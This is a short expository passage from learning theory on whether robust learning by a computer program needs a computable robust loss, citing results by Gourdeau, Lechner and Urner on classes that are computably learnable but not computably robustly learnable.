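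A learner may not need to compute the robust loss, however. If H contains only h, for example, the learner can return h without looking at any data. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner showed that robust learning by a program does not in general require a computable robust loss. They also found classes that no program can learn robustly, even though a program can learn them in the ordinary sense and a learner that need not be a program can learn them robustly. For digital images with a fixed perturbation radius, a program could in principle check all 10^3,780 perturbations of each image, so the obstacle there is running time.
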